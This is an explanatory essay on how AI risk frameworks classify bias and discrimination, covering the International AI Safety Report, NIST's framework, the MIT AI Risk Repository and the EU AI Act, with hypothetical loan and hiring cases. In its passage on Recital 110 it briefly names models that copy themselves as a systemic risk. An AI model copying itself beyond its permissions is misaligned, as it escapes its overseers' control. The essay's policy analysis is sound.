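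Bias also overlaps with the other two malfunctions, reliability problems and loss of control. The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists a failure to reflect "unbiased knowledge" among the reliability problems. Its section on loss of control defines misalignment as conflict with human intentions or values, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If the standard is society's values, a biased loan model can be misaligned whatever its developer wanted, which is not true under DeepMind's definition. But the section then uses a narrower test when discussing loss of control itself, conflict with the intentions of both developers and users.

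Several of the report's examples of bias are hard to describe as malfunctions. The first two columns below come from the 2025 edition, and the third is based on the ordinary meaning of "malfunction."

| Source of bias | Example | Has the system malfunctioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced training data | A classifier trained on images that are 80% male recognises women poorly | Yes, it does its own task badly |
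| Wrong setting | An English-only model serves people who speak other languages | Yes, though the fault may lie with whoever deployed it |
| Labellers' prejudice | Annotators mark poorer people's speech as unprofessional | Not if the developer wanted to reproduce the labels |
| Past discrimination | A hiring model learns from records that favour certain groups | Not if the developer wanted to predict past choices |
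| Users' feedback | A recommendation system shows more of whatever gets engagement | No, this is what the developer built it to do |

The International AI Safety Report also names content filters as a source of political bias. Companies add these filters to block certain outputs, so a filter that causes bias by blocking them is working as intended rather than malfunctioning.

"Malfunction" is also the wrong word for the credit model that predicts repayment accurately in an unequal society, since it does what the bank bought it to do. The report's four sections on malicious use cover fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They leave out a bank that deliberately uses a model to exclude black applicants, though that sounds like malicious use. The same two cases are hard to place in the categories of DeepMind's paper.

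If "malfunction" were broadened to include any system that fails to do what society expects, the accurate credit model would count as malfunctioning when society disapproved of its results. Engineers could then no longer infer from the label that there was something to repair.

### Dobbe's objection

A week after the 2025 edition came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected to the report's whole approach in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025). Dobbe argues from system safety, a discipline that has dealt with the hazards of software for decades. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole arrangement of software, operators, managers and rules. On this view, anyone trying to establish that a credit model is safe would have to examine the model and also ask whether the loan officer can overrule it, whether applicants can appeal, and whether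 anyone at the bank compares refusals by race.

Dobbe says that the report acknowledges system safety but leaves it out of the executive summary and concentrates on technical remedies. The report's pages on bias concentrate less on technical remedies. They call for teams with legal and social expertise and say that affected groups should take part. Dobbe doesn't discuss bias or any other single risk in detail.

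He also argues that foreseeable malfunctions should not be presented as causes of "unintended harms", an objection that applies more directly to bias. The 2025 report documents at length how models absorb prejudice from their data. A firm that has read this and still sells an untested hiring model may not intend to discriminate, but it can hardly claim that discrimination was unforeseeable. Calling the result a malfunction therefore makes it sound more accidental than it is.

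Dobbe also complained that the report listed risks without saying how complete the list was or how the risks had been chosen. The 2026 edition shortened the list and gave a reason. Dobbe was one of that edition's informal reviewers.

### Out of scope in 2026

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues cut the sections on particular risks from thirteen to eight and covered only "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say in a footnote that this scope is narrower than in 2025, when the report "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". In his foreword, Bengio says that the change followed extensive consultation. The malfunction category now contains only reliability and loss of control.

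The International AI Safety Report 2026 still covers parts of the subject under other names. It notes that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, but treats this as a limit on capability, where the 2025 report treated it as part of bias. It also mentions fairness as one of the broader concerns that governments recognised at Bletchley. The executive summary uses "automation bias" in a different sense, to mean people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

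The main argument for narrowing the report's scope is that governments most need help where the evidence is thin. They may adopt useless rules if they act early, or respond too late if they wait. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma" and says it is most acute where scientific understanding is weakest. Bias is more familiar, and the 2025 edition listed it among the harms that were "already well established".

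This argument doesn't explain the choice of topics very well. The 2026 report still covers harms from AI-generated media, for which it says there is now robust evidence. Bias may also be a well-established harm, but the 2025 report said that nobody knew how to measure it in general or how well the remedies would work in real systems.

The focus on frontier AI is a better justification for leaving out bias. Fake videos become more convincing as models improve, whereas a crude scorecard can discriminate as thoroughly as an advanced model. But advanced models can also make bias more harmful. The 2026 report keeps reliability partly because AI agents act with little supervision, which leaves people less time to step in before a failure does harm. People would have the same difficulty with an agent that rejected job applicants because of bias.

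### Whether the UN panel has taken over

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also argues that other bodies cover the broader concerns, and it names the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he knows what each body has left to the other. However, the panel had not yet published its first assessment when the safety report came out in February 2026. The United Nations published that assessment in July as the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

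The panel has taken up part of the subject. It says that many AI harms fall disproportionately on disadvantaged people, and gives the example of sexual deepfakes, which mostly harm women and children. It also warns that training on consolidated datasets may produce systems that reflect dominant languages and perspectives and marginalise others. But its executive summary doesn't mention discrimination in lending or hiring, and the word "bias" appears only in a promise to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism.

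The UN's web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* lists "human rights, information & democracy" as one of seven areas of work. The panel also plans to publish briefs on particular themes and another annual report in time for a meeting in May 2027. But the panel, like the safety report, deals mainly with general-purpose AI, so a single-purpose system such as a bank's credit scorecard is marginal to both.

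In its chapter on human rights, the UN's scientific panel writes that the "primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions" rather than individual outputs, which describes discrimination better than "malfunction" does. The panel was writing about how systems target and influence people, but the point could also apply to a bank that chooses a postcode rule because postcodes predict default. Salvaggio (2026) quotes the sentence with approval in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but argues that much of the rest of the report undermines it, because the panel defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it.

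The case against the 2026 omission is mostly that it weakens bias's standing as a safety issue. The 2025 report gave bias a section alongside loss of control, so officials responsible for AI safety had a reason to treat it as part of their job. The 2026 footnote placing bias out of scope gives them a reason to leave it to others, and some national AI institutes have also changed their mandates. Chinasa Okolo, who contributed the interim edition's analysis of bias, urged in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024) that such work be "highly considered" in global debates. She was one of the report's writers in 2025 but not in 2026.

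The choice of scope is not purely scientific either. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that decisions about what counts as an AI risk inevitably reflect political assumptions. He is writing about the UN panel, but his point applies equally to the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned.

It is hard to show that the omission has changed what any government does, and a report that tried to cover every harm from AI would be less useful. The 2026 report is also open about the change. But it left the subject to a panel that, in February 2026, had not yet published anything on it, and a one-page summary of the 2025 findings on bias would have been easy to include.

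## NIST and the MIT AI Risk Repository: bias filed by the harm it does

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats unfairness as a fault in its own right. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, one of which is "fair with harmful bias managed". A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland runs the AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks whose category 1.1 is "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation". A biased loan model belongs under both headings because of what happens to the applicants, regardless of what information the model had or whether it malfunctioned.

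### Safe and still unfair

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, describes the seven characteristics, which in short are validity, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The list also works as a list of failures, since a system can lack any of these characteristics.

NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international standard, under which a system should not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". A refused loan doesn't obviously endanger any of these, so a biased credit model can be safe and still untrustworthy. NIST lists fairness alongside safety rather than as part of it, so it didn't have to decide whether bias is a safety problem.

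The line between fairness and validity is less clear. NIST says that systems which generalise poorly beyond their training data are less trustworthy, and that developers may want to break down accuracy by "data segments". A speech recogniser that keeps mishearing older women would therefore fail on validity even if nobody considered fairness. This overlap is a minor problem, because NIST says the characteristics influence each other and expects companies to weigh them together.

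NIST chose the awkward phrase "fair with harmful bias managed" deliberately. It writes that bias "is not always a negative phenomenon", so it asks companies to address only harmful bias, and to manage it rather than remove it. It also distinguishes reducing bias from achieving fairness. For example, a hiring website might make equally good predictions for every racial group but still be unusable for blind applicants. By NIST's standards, its developers would have reduced one bias without making the site fair.

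NIST's framework leaves the choice of fairness metrics and cut-offs to "human judgment", so a company whose screening tool passes 60% of men and 30% of women can't learn from it whether that gap is acceptable. A congressional task force said in 2024 that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and is not a standards document, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

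NIST gives companies a procedure with four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For a hiring tool, this could mean putting someone in charge of bias, working out which applicants the tool might disadvantage, comparing results between groups, and deciding whether to repair the tool or drop it. Two companies could follow the procedure conscientiously and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

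### Three sources of bias in one hiring tool

Below the level of harm, NIST sorts bias by cause. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (NIST Special Publication 1270, 2022) divides the sources of bias into systemic, computational and human ones, and the framework uses the same division. NIST says that systemic bias can come from datasets, from an organisation's customs or from the wider society. Computational bias often comes from samples that don't represent the people a system will be used on. Human bias, which the framework calls "human-cognitive", concerns how people interpret a system's output and fill in what it leaves out.

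A single hiring tool can have all three. Suppose a supermarket chain ranks applicants for store manager using software that predicts who will get good performance reviews. The software was trained on the records of the chain's last 1,000 managers, 900 men and 100 women.

The chain has always valued managers who once worked night shifts. Its senior managers worked those shifts themselves and give such managers better reviews. Fewer women took night shifts, often because they had children to look after. The software learns to reward night work. This bias is systemic, and it existed before the chain bought any software.

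Only eight of the 100 women had taken a career break, and five of those eight happened to get poor reviews. The software then treats career breaks as a bad sign for women because of five people. That is a computational bias, since a larger sample might well have shown no such pattern.

The recruiter then sees a score of 71 for a man and 66 for a woman. The vendor's manual says differences of less than ten points mean little, but he treats the man as the better candidate. The woman's CV doesn't explain why she left her last job, and he assumes her score reflects something bad. This is human bias, and it would remain even if the scores were as good as the manual claims.

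The usual fix for one of these problems can make another worse. To correct the error about career breaks, the vendor might add the records of 10,000 managers from other chains. If those chains also favour people who worked nights, the new data will make the software more accurate about career breaks but reinforce its penalty for applicants without night work. The sources also overlap, because the chain's customs are part of the reason the sample contained so few women.

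NIST adds that each kind of bias can occur without "prejudice, partiality, or discriminatory intent". The supermarket chain's tool can be unfair to women even if nobody at the chain dislikes them. The label would stay the same if somebody did want the bias, whereas under Google DeepMind's definitions it would change.

If the chain replaced its software with a language model that wrote a paragraph about each applicant, NIST's later profile for generative AI would also apply. NIST released the profile in July 2024 to help organisations identify the risks particular to such systems, according to the agency's main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. One of its headings is "Harmful Bias and Homogenization". Homogenization means that outputs become too much alike, as they would if the language model described every promising manager as "decisive" and marked down applicants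 who presented themselves in any other way. That could disadvantage people writing in a second language, but homogenization can also occur without harmful bias against any particular group.

### What the White House asked NIST to delete

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July and held in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, recommends that NIST revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the web edition of the framework's opening pages, now carries a notice mentioning this request and a revision in progress.

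How much text this would remove depends on how broadly NIST reads the request. The framework's passage on fairness says that fairness "includes concerns for equality and equity", and its executive summary says that responsible AI should produce "equitable" technology. On a narrow reading, NIST could delete those words and little else, since the request doesn't mention bias or discrimination. The characteristic "fair with harmful bias managed" would stay, along with the three sources of bias. If NIST read the request more broadly, it might treat systemic bias, which it partly locates in "the broader society", as a diversity concept and cut that too. A search for the word "diversity" would also find a sentence recommending a "breadth and diversity of input" from interested parties, which the White House probably didn't mean to remove.

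The Action Plan next recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". So the word "bias" may well stay in the framework, with political slant becoming a larger part of its meaning. Bengio's 2025 safety report had already extended its definition of bias to "worldviews".

NIST's statement that bias doesn't require intent may be a bigger problem than the word "equity", because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now defines employment discrimination by motive. The two positions are compatible, because a company may choose to manage bias that the law doesn't forbid. But to make the framework follow the legal opinion, officials would have to rewrite its account of bias, which isn't among the Action Plan's recommendations.

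Companies that use the framework have mostly asked for limited changes to it. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked Commerce Department officials, who oversee NIST and were preparing what the letter called "targeted modifications", to keep the framework's "core structure and functions", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). In the passages the article quotes, the associations praise the framework for being flexible and voluntary and for providing a common language. Those passages don't mention fairness, so the letter is weak evidence that industry would defend the framework's text on fairness.

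In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require federal agencies to use the framework, except for national security systems. The bill has one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor, and FedScoop reports that it went to a House committee. If it passed after the framework's revision, agencies might have to follow a different text from the one the bill's sponsors have read.

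As of early October 2026, more than fourteen months after the request, NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under that name. The page's title follows a recent executive order that requires agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The revision may therefore come out under a new name. Until it does, the 2023 text, which includes equity, remains current.

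When a taxonomy gives a harm its own heading, companies can find it easily, and so can a government that wants it removed from the taxonomy. The International AI Safety Report also had a separate section on bias, which the 2026 edition could drop without disturbing the rest.

### Two codings for each risk

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) combines existing lists of AI risks, reporting 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The MIT team's search found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945, stopping when software estimated that further reading was unlikely to turn up anything relevant, and found 43 suitable documents. Recommendations from experts between May 2024 and December 2025 added another 31. Of the 74, only 25 are peer-reviewed articles, and 27 don't define the type of AI they cover.

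The team then coded the risks twice, once by cause and once by domain. The causal coding records three things:

- Entity: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk.
- Intent: whether the outcome was expected or unexpected.
- Timing: whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each of the three also has an "other" option, for risks that fit neither description or that the original authors left vague.

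The second coding sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The first domain, "Discrimination & toxicity", has three subdomains. Subdomain 1.1, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation", covers unequal treatment that leads to unfair outcomes or unfair representation. Subdomain 1.2 covers exposure to toxic content such as hate speech. Subdomain 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups", covers systems that are more accurate for some groups than for others.

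Slattery and colleagues built both codings by choosing an existing taxonomy and revising it to fit the risks they had collected. The list of domains goes back to a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which divided those risks into six areas and put "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity" first. The number 1.1 comes from that earlier order and doesn't reflect how serious or common discrimination is. Researchers at DeepMind had thus given discrimination its own heading four years before others at the company described a biased loan model as misaligned.

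DeepMind's definitions left open the case of the software firm that audited its credit model in March and kept the postcode rule despite the gap. The repository's definition of intent would settle it. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The firm expects the gap after the audit, so on a literal reading the harm was unintentional until March and intentional from then on. This fits Dobbe's complaint that foreseeable failures shouldn't be treated as unintended. The definition may also be too harsh on developers, because it puts a firm that tolerates a side effect in the same class as one that set out to exclude people.

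Slattery and colleagues could apply the causal coding to only 1,480 of the 1,725 risks, or 86%. Another 136 had too little information to code, and the team discarded 87 that weren't risks, such as an entry reading only "Governance - Regulation". About a fifth of the coded risks went under "other", the option for cases where people and AI systems cause harm together or where the cause is ambiguous. Discrimination often fits this description, as when a loan officer follows a bad score he could have overruled.

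Slattery and colleagues also stress that the coding describes how existing taxonomies attribute risks. If most authors wrote "the algorithm discriminates", coders would record an AI system as the cause even where a manager had chosen the algorithm to discriminate. Similarly, the number of entries in a category shows how often it appears in existing lists, and it may appear there because earlier lists included it.

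### One label, several repairs

The table applies the repository's definitions to versions of the bank's loan model. Slattery and colleagues did not code these cases, and other coders might reasonably disagree about some of them.

| Version of the loan model | Domain | Entity and intent | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses a postcode that stands in for race | 1.1 | AI, unintentional | Remove the postcode |
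| It learned from prejudiced loan officers | 1.1 | AI, unintentional | Train it on repayments instead |
| It is less accurate for people with thin credit files | 1.3 | AI, unintentional | Collect rent records |
| The bank chose it to keep out black applicants | 1.1 | Human, intentional | Take action against the bank |
| It predicts repayment accurately in an unequal society | 1.1 if the result is unfair | Other | Probably outside the model |

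The bank that discriminates on purpose was hard to place in DeepMind's paper and in Bengio's 2025 report. The MIT repository puts its conduct in 1.1 with the other cases of discrimination, and the causal coding records that it was intentional. The main advantage of sorting by harm is that anyone who searches the repository for discrimination can find deliberate and accidental cases in the same place. This matters because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know which kind of case hers is.

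The accurate model could at least be filed under 1.1, but only if its results are unfair, and people disagree about that. The definition of 1.1 uses the word "unfair" twice without explaining it. A coder who thinks it is fair for lenders to act on true differences in income would leave the case out, or perhaps file it under subdomain 6.2, which covers social and economic inequality from the widespread use of AI. Sorting by harm avoids arguments about what the model had learned, but someone still has to decide what counts as a harm.

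An engineer can't tell from the label what to repair. Removing the postcode leaves prejudiced training records uncorrected, and a bank can stay prejudiced after its model is retrained. Even with the causal coding added, the postcode model and the model that copied loan officers are both classified as 1.1, AI and unintentional. Both faults probably arose before deployment too, yet they need different repairs. NIST's three sources are more useful here because they direct attention to customs, samples or the people reading the scores.

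Subdomain 1.1 also combines allocational and representational harms, so it covers both a lender that refuses black applicants and an image generator that draws only male pilots. Its parent domain, "Discrimination & toxicity", includes profanity as well, so a high total for that domain could mean that many authors are concerned about discrimination, profanity or both.

This grouping is tolerable in an index. Slattery and colleagues wanted to help people compare frameworks that use different words for the same problem, and a reader who finds an entry under 1.1 can look up the details in the original document. The grouping would cause trouble if a company assumed that every entry in the category had the same cause and bought a single "debiasing" product to fix them all.

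### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Several of the researchers behind the repository later asked which of its 24 subdomains matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, give their reasons, read one another's answers and can then revise their own.

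Experts estimated how severe the harm from risks in their own field would be over the next five years by assigning probabilities to five levels, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming cost-effective precautions. "Substantial" harm could mean a financial loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy.

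Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores ranged from 3.44 to 3.49, assuming nothing changed. Discrimination was also not among the five most common answers when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

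Still, the experts gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with precautions. For discrimination, harm on that scale is hard to picture in financial terms. If each victim of a biased loan model lost $5,000, it would take 20 million victims for losses to reach $100 billion. Losses for 10,000 victims would total $50 million, which is only "substantial" on the scale. The scale also covered human and civil rights, so some experts may have imagined a catastrophe of that kind. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm and that the thresholds for them may not be equivalent.

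The percentages are averages of personal opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The order of the risks also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' main concerns but twentieth for severity. The severity scale reserves its top level for catastrophes, so it suits an engineered pandemic better than discrimination, which Saeri and colleagues list among the harms that already affect people daily. The low placing is a reason not to expect discrimination to cause a disaster by 2030, but a much weaker reason to spend less on preventing it, because a certain, moderate harm can do more damage in total than a severe, unlikely one.

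The experts' views on particular sectors are easier to apply. Their median rating of health care's vulnerability to discrimination was 4 out of 5, the same as for loss of privacy. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data, analysis or reporting.

The experts surveyed also rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI received medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant argued that making them responsible would reinforce the harm, because they have so little power to prevent it.

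Saeri and colleagues defend the emphasis on general-purpose developers by pointing out that one model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a precaution inside the model can reduce several risks at once. They add that the companies using a model would often act too late to prevent the most severe harms. This argument is persuasive for weapons, but a bank's credit scorecard may involve no general-purpose developer, and the bank can change the pattern of refusals by moving its cut-off. The ratings can't show how far the experts considered such differences, because each one combines an actor's duty to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing the harm, so a regulator could score highly for discrimination without having caused any.

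## The EU AI Act: discrimination split between two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, attaches legal duties to its categories of risk. It treats AI systems much like other products that companies must make safe before selling. The category a harm falls into determines which company must act, from what date, and which authority can fine it. Discrimination comes up under both the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and lending, and its separate rules for "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

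### Hiring and lending tools

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Annex III lists uses such as filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and judging creditworthiness. A listed system can be exempt from this label if it poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals, as software that scores applicants normally does. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that credit systems, for example, may mask bias based on customers' ethnicity or where they live.

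Whether a system is high-risk under the Act doesn't depend on the model's knowledge or the developer's intentions. The credit model with the postcode rule is high-risk even if the software firm is content with it, and so is the model that predicts repayment accurately in an unequal society. Both were hard to classify under Google DeepMind's definitions. But "high-risk" means only that certain duties apply, and a system can be high-risk without discriminating against anyone.

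The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, has the most direct duty. The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible.

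The supermarket chain's hiring software could fail both requirements. Its training data, drawn from 900 men and 100 women, may include too few women to be sufficiently representative, and the separate duty to examine data for bias covers the software's penalty for applicants who hadn't worked nights. Article 10 also specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, as would happen if the managers this software picked became its next training examples.

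Like NIST's framework, Article 10 doesn't set a numerical limit on bias. Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the detail. A European standard on managing bias was still in development, according to guidance that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, wrote before the Act's latest amendments. *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations* (2025) finds that the high-risk rules cover both input data and the monitoring of results, but are often inconsistent and raise doubts about computational feasibility.

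A vendor checking for racial bias also needs data on people's race, which EU data protection law restricts companies from processing. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026, moves this exception to a new Article 4a. It also extends the exception to employers and banks that use high-risk systems, and to companies that make or use other AI. They may process sensitive data to find and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards and may not give any other party access to it, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor. Sex and age aren't among the restricted categories, so vendors never needed the exception to check for bias by sex or age.

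Employers may use Article 4a, but it expressly does not oblige them to look for bias, so an employer that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to test it.

The preamble to the Omnibus lists bias alongside unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness among the risks "inherent to AI systems", which is close to calling it a malfunction. According to another passage, bias can also result from the actions of deployers, the organisations that use a system. Article 27 separately requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm those groups might suffer. They must also describe who will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the result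 to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the rules. The article does not require them to give up a system that does badly in the assessment.

According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of Annex III systems that judge creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. So a private bank that scores loan applicants must carry out the assessment, but a private supermarket that scores job applicants normally doesn't have to.

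The Omnibus also lets deployers cite or copy relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, worries that deployers could use this as a shortcut and narrow their AI Act assessment to data protection. The concern is reasonable, because a bank can store every application securely and still unfairly refuse black applicants.

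### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of such risks. A single sentence on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists the ways in which models can "give rise to harmful bias and discrimination" alongside weapons development, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A recital guides how courts and regulators interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

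The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chairs of the code's safety chapter.

The first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft, published on 19 December according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, divided risks into two tiers. Nuclear risks and loss of human oversight were in the upper tier, while fundamental rights were among the "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, published in March 2025, put "risk to non-discrimination" on the optional list, as Tech Policy Press's *Human Rights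 Are Universal, Not Optional* reported.

Civil society groups wanted discrimination restored to the compulsory risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that the drafters had counted only risks that arise strictly from a model's "high-impact capabilities". This excluded risks that Recital 110 had already recognised. The paper also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which treats privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks. But that report gives little support for including discrimination, because it classifies bias under malfunctions and uses "systemic" to mean harm from widespread deployment.

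A joint letter published by CDT (2025) argued on more practical grounds that if providers could choose which of these risks to consider, independent assessors would examine only the chosen ones. Providers could also argue that they didn't have to tell European companies building on their models about the risks they hadn't chosen. A company building a hiring tool could then lose information about discrimination, the risk it most needs to check.

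The drafters' reading has support in the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Even a simple scorecard can discriminate, so it is odd to call discrimination a risk specific to the most advanced models. The drafters could also point out that the Act already has rules for hiring and lending tools, and that a model's provider may not know who will use it to screen CVs.

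Tech Policy Press also describes an unnamed participant in one discussion who wanted fewer requirements on AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. This may be a reason to shorten the list, but not to remove discrimination in particular. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025) to some of the risks the third draft had kept, and counted two of the categories among the "most problematic".

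The argument from capabilities omits reach, which Recital 110 also lists as increasing systemic risk. Suppose 40 vendors build hiring tools on the same language model, and the model slightly favours men, so that each tool passes 30% of men and 27% of equally qualified women. A vendor that tests its tool on 500 men and 500 women will typically find a gap of about 3 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly three times in ten, so the vendor might reasonably ignore it. But if each tool screens 500 women, the tools will together reject about 600 more of the 20,000 women than they would at the men's pass rate. The model's provider could easily find the gap with a test 40 times as large, but only if it had a reason to test for it.

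So there is a good case for giving model providers some duty to look for discrimination, even if it doesn't depend on advanced capabilities. The final Code, published in July 2025, gives them a weak one. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask signatories to identify systemic risks by two routes. Four risks are compulsory for everyone, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them:

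- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

To identify any other risks, signatories of the Code start from broad types, which include risks to fundamental rights (ALLAI, 2025). They list the risks that could come from their model, analyse the nature and sources of each, and decide which are systemic. They must therefore consider fundamental rights, but may conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of their model. If they conclude that it is, they must develop scenarios, test the model, decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't.

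A signatory would find it somewhat hard to overlook discrimination in good faith. Samwald and colleagues suggest consulting literature reviews and incident databases, and research on biased hiring software is easy to find. Signatories must also take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. The AI Office could therefore send every signatory the evidence on discrimination and ask what the signatory had concluded from it. Without such pressure, a provider that wants a short list of risks can probably defend leaving discrimination off it.

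### A rejected applicant in November 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties were also due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU can therefore enforce the general-purpose rules, under which a company may decide that discrimination isn't its concern, for sixteen months before any company has to follow the high-risk rules that require it to look for discrimination.

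The European Parliament and Council justify the delay by pointing out that technical standards are late and many national authorities aren't ready. *AI Omnibus*, by the civil society organisation ECNL, calls the delay the most consequential change and says ECNL opposed it from the start. The lack of standards is a real problem for bias testing, because vendors have to guess how much testing is enough. But a vendor can compare its results for men and women without a standard, so legislators could have kept the earlier date for a basic check.

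Suppose a woman of Turkish descent applies for a job at a private logistics company in Germany in November 2026. The company uses a screening tool that a small vendor built on a large language model, and the tool rejects her. The table shows who has duties under the Act, with a public employer included for comparison.

| Who | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the language model | Manage systemic risks, which may include discrimination | Enforceable since August 2026 for newer models |
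| Vendor of the screening tool | Examine data for bias and mitigate it | December 2027 for new or significantly redesigned tools |
| Private employer | Use the tool as instructed, with human oversight | December 2027 for new or significantly redesigned tools |
| Public employer | The same, plus a fundamental-rights assessment | December 2027, or by August 2030 for older tools |

The vendor of this tool may never have to comply with Article 10. If it puts the tool on the market before December 2027, the tool is exempt until its design changes significantly, even if the vendor keeps selling it to new employers. It is unclear whether retraining the tool on new CVs would count as a significant change. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch early and leave the design alone, even if it is biased.

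A vendor that has to comply may have only written instructions for somebody else's language model, in which case it can't inspect the training data. Article 25 requires the vendor and the model's maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs. This requirement also covers makers of openly licensed general-purpose models.

An employer could also paste CVs into a general chatbot instead of using a vendor's system. The employer might then become the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would have to cooperate with the employer, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to specify this.

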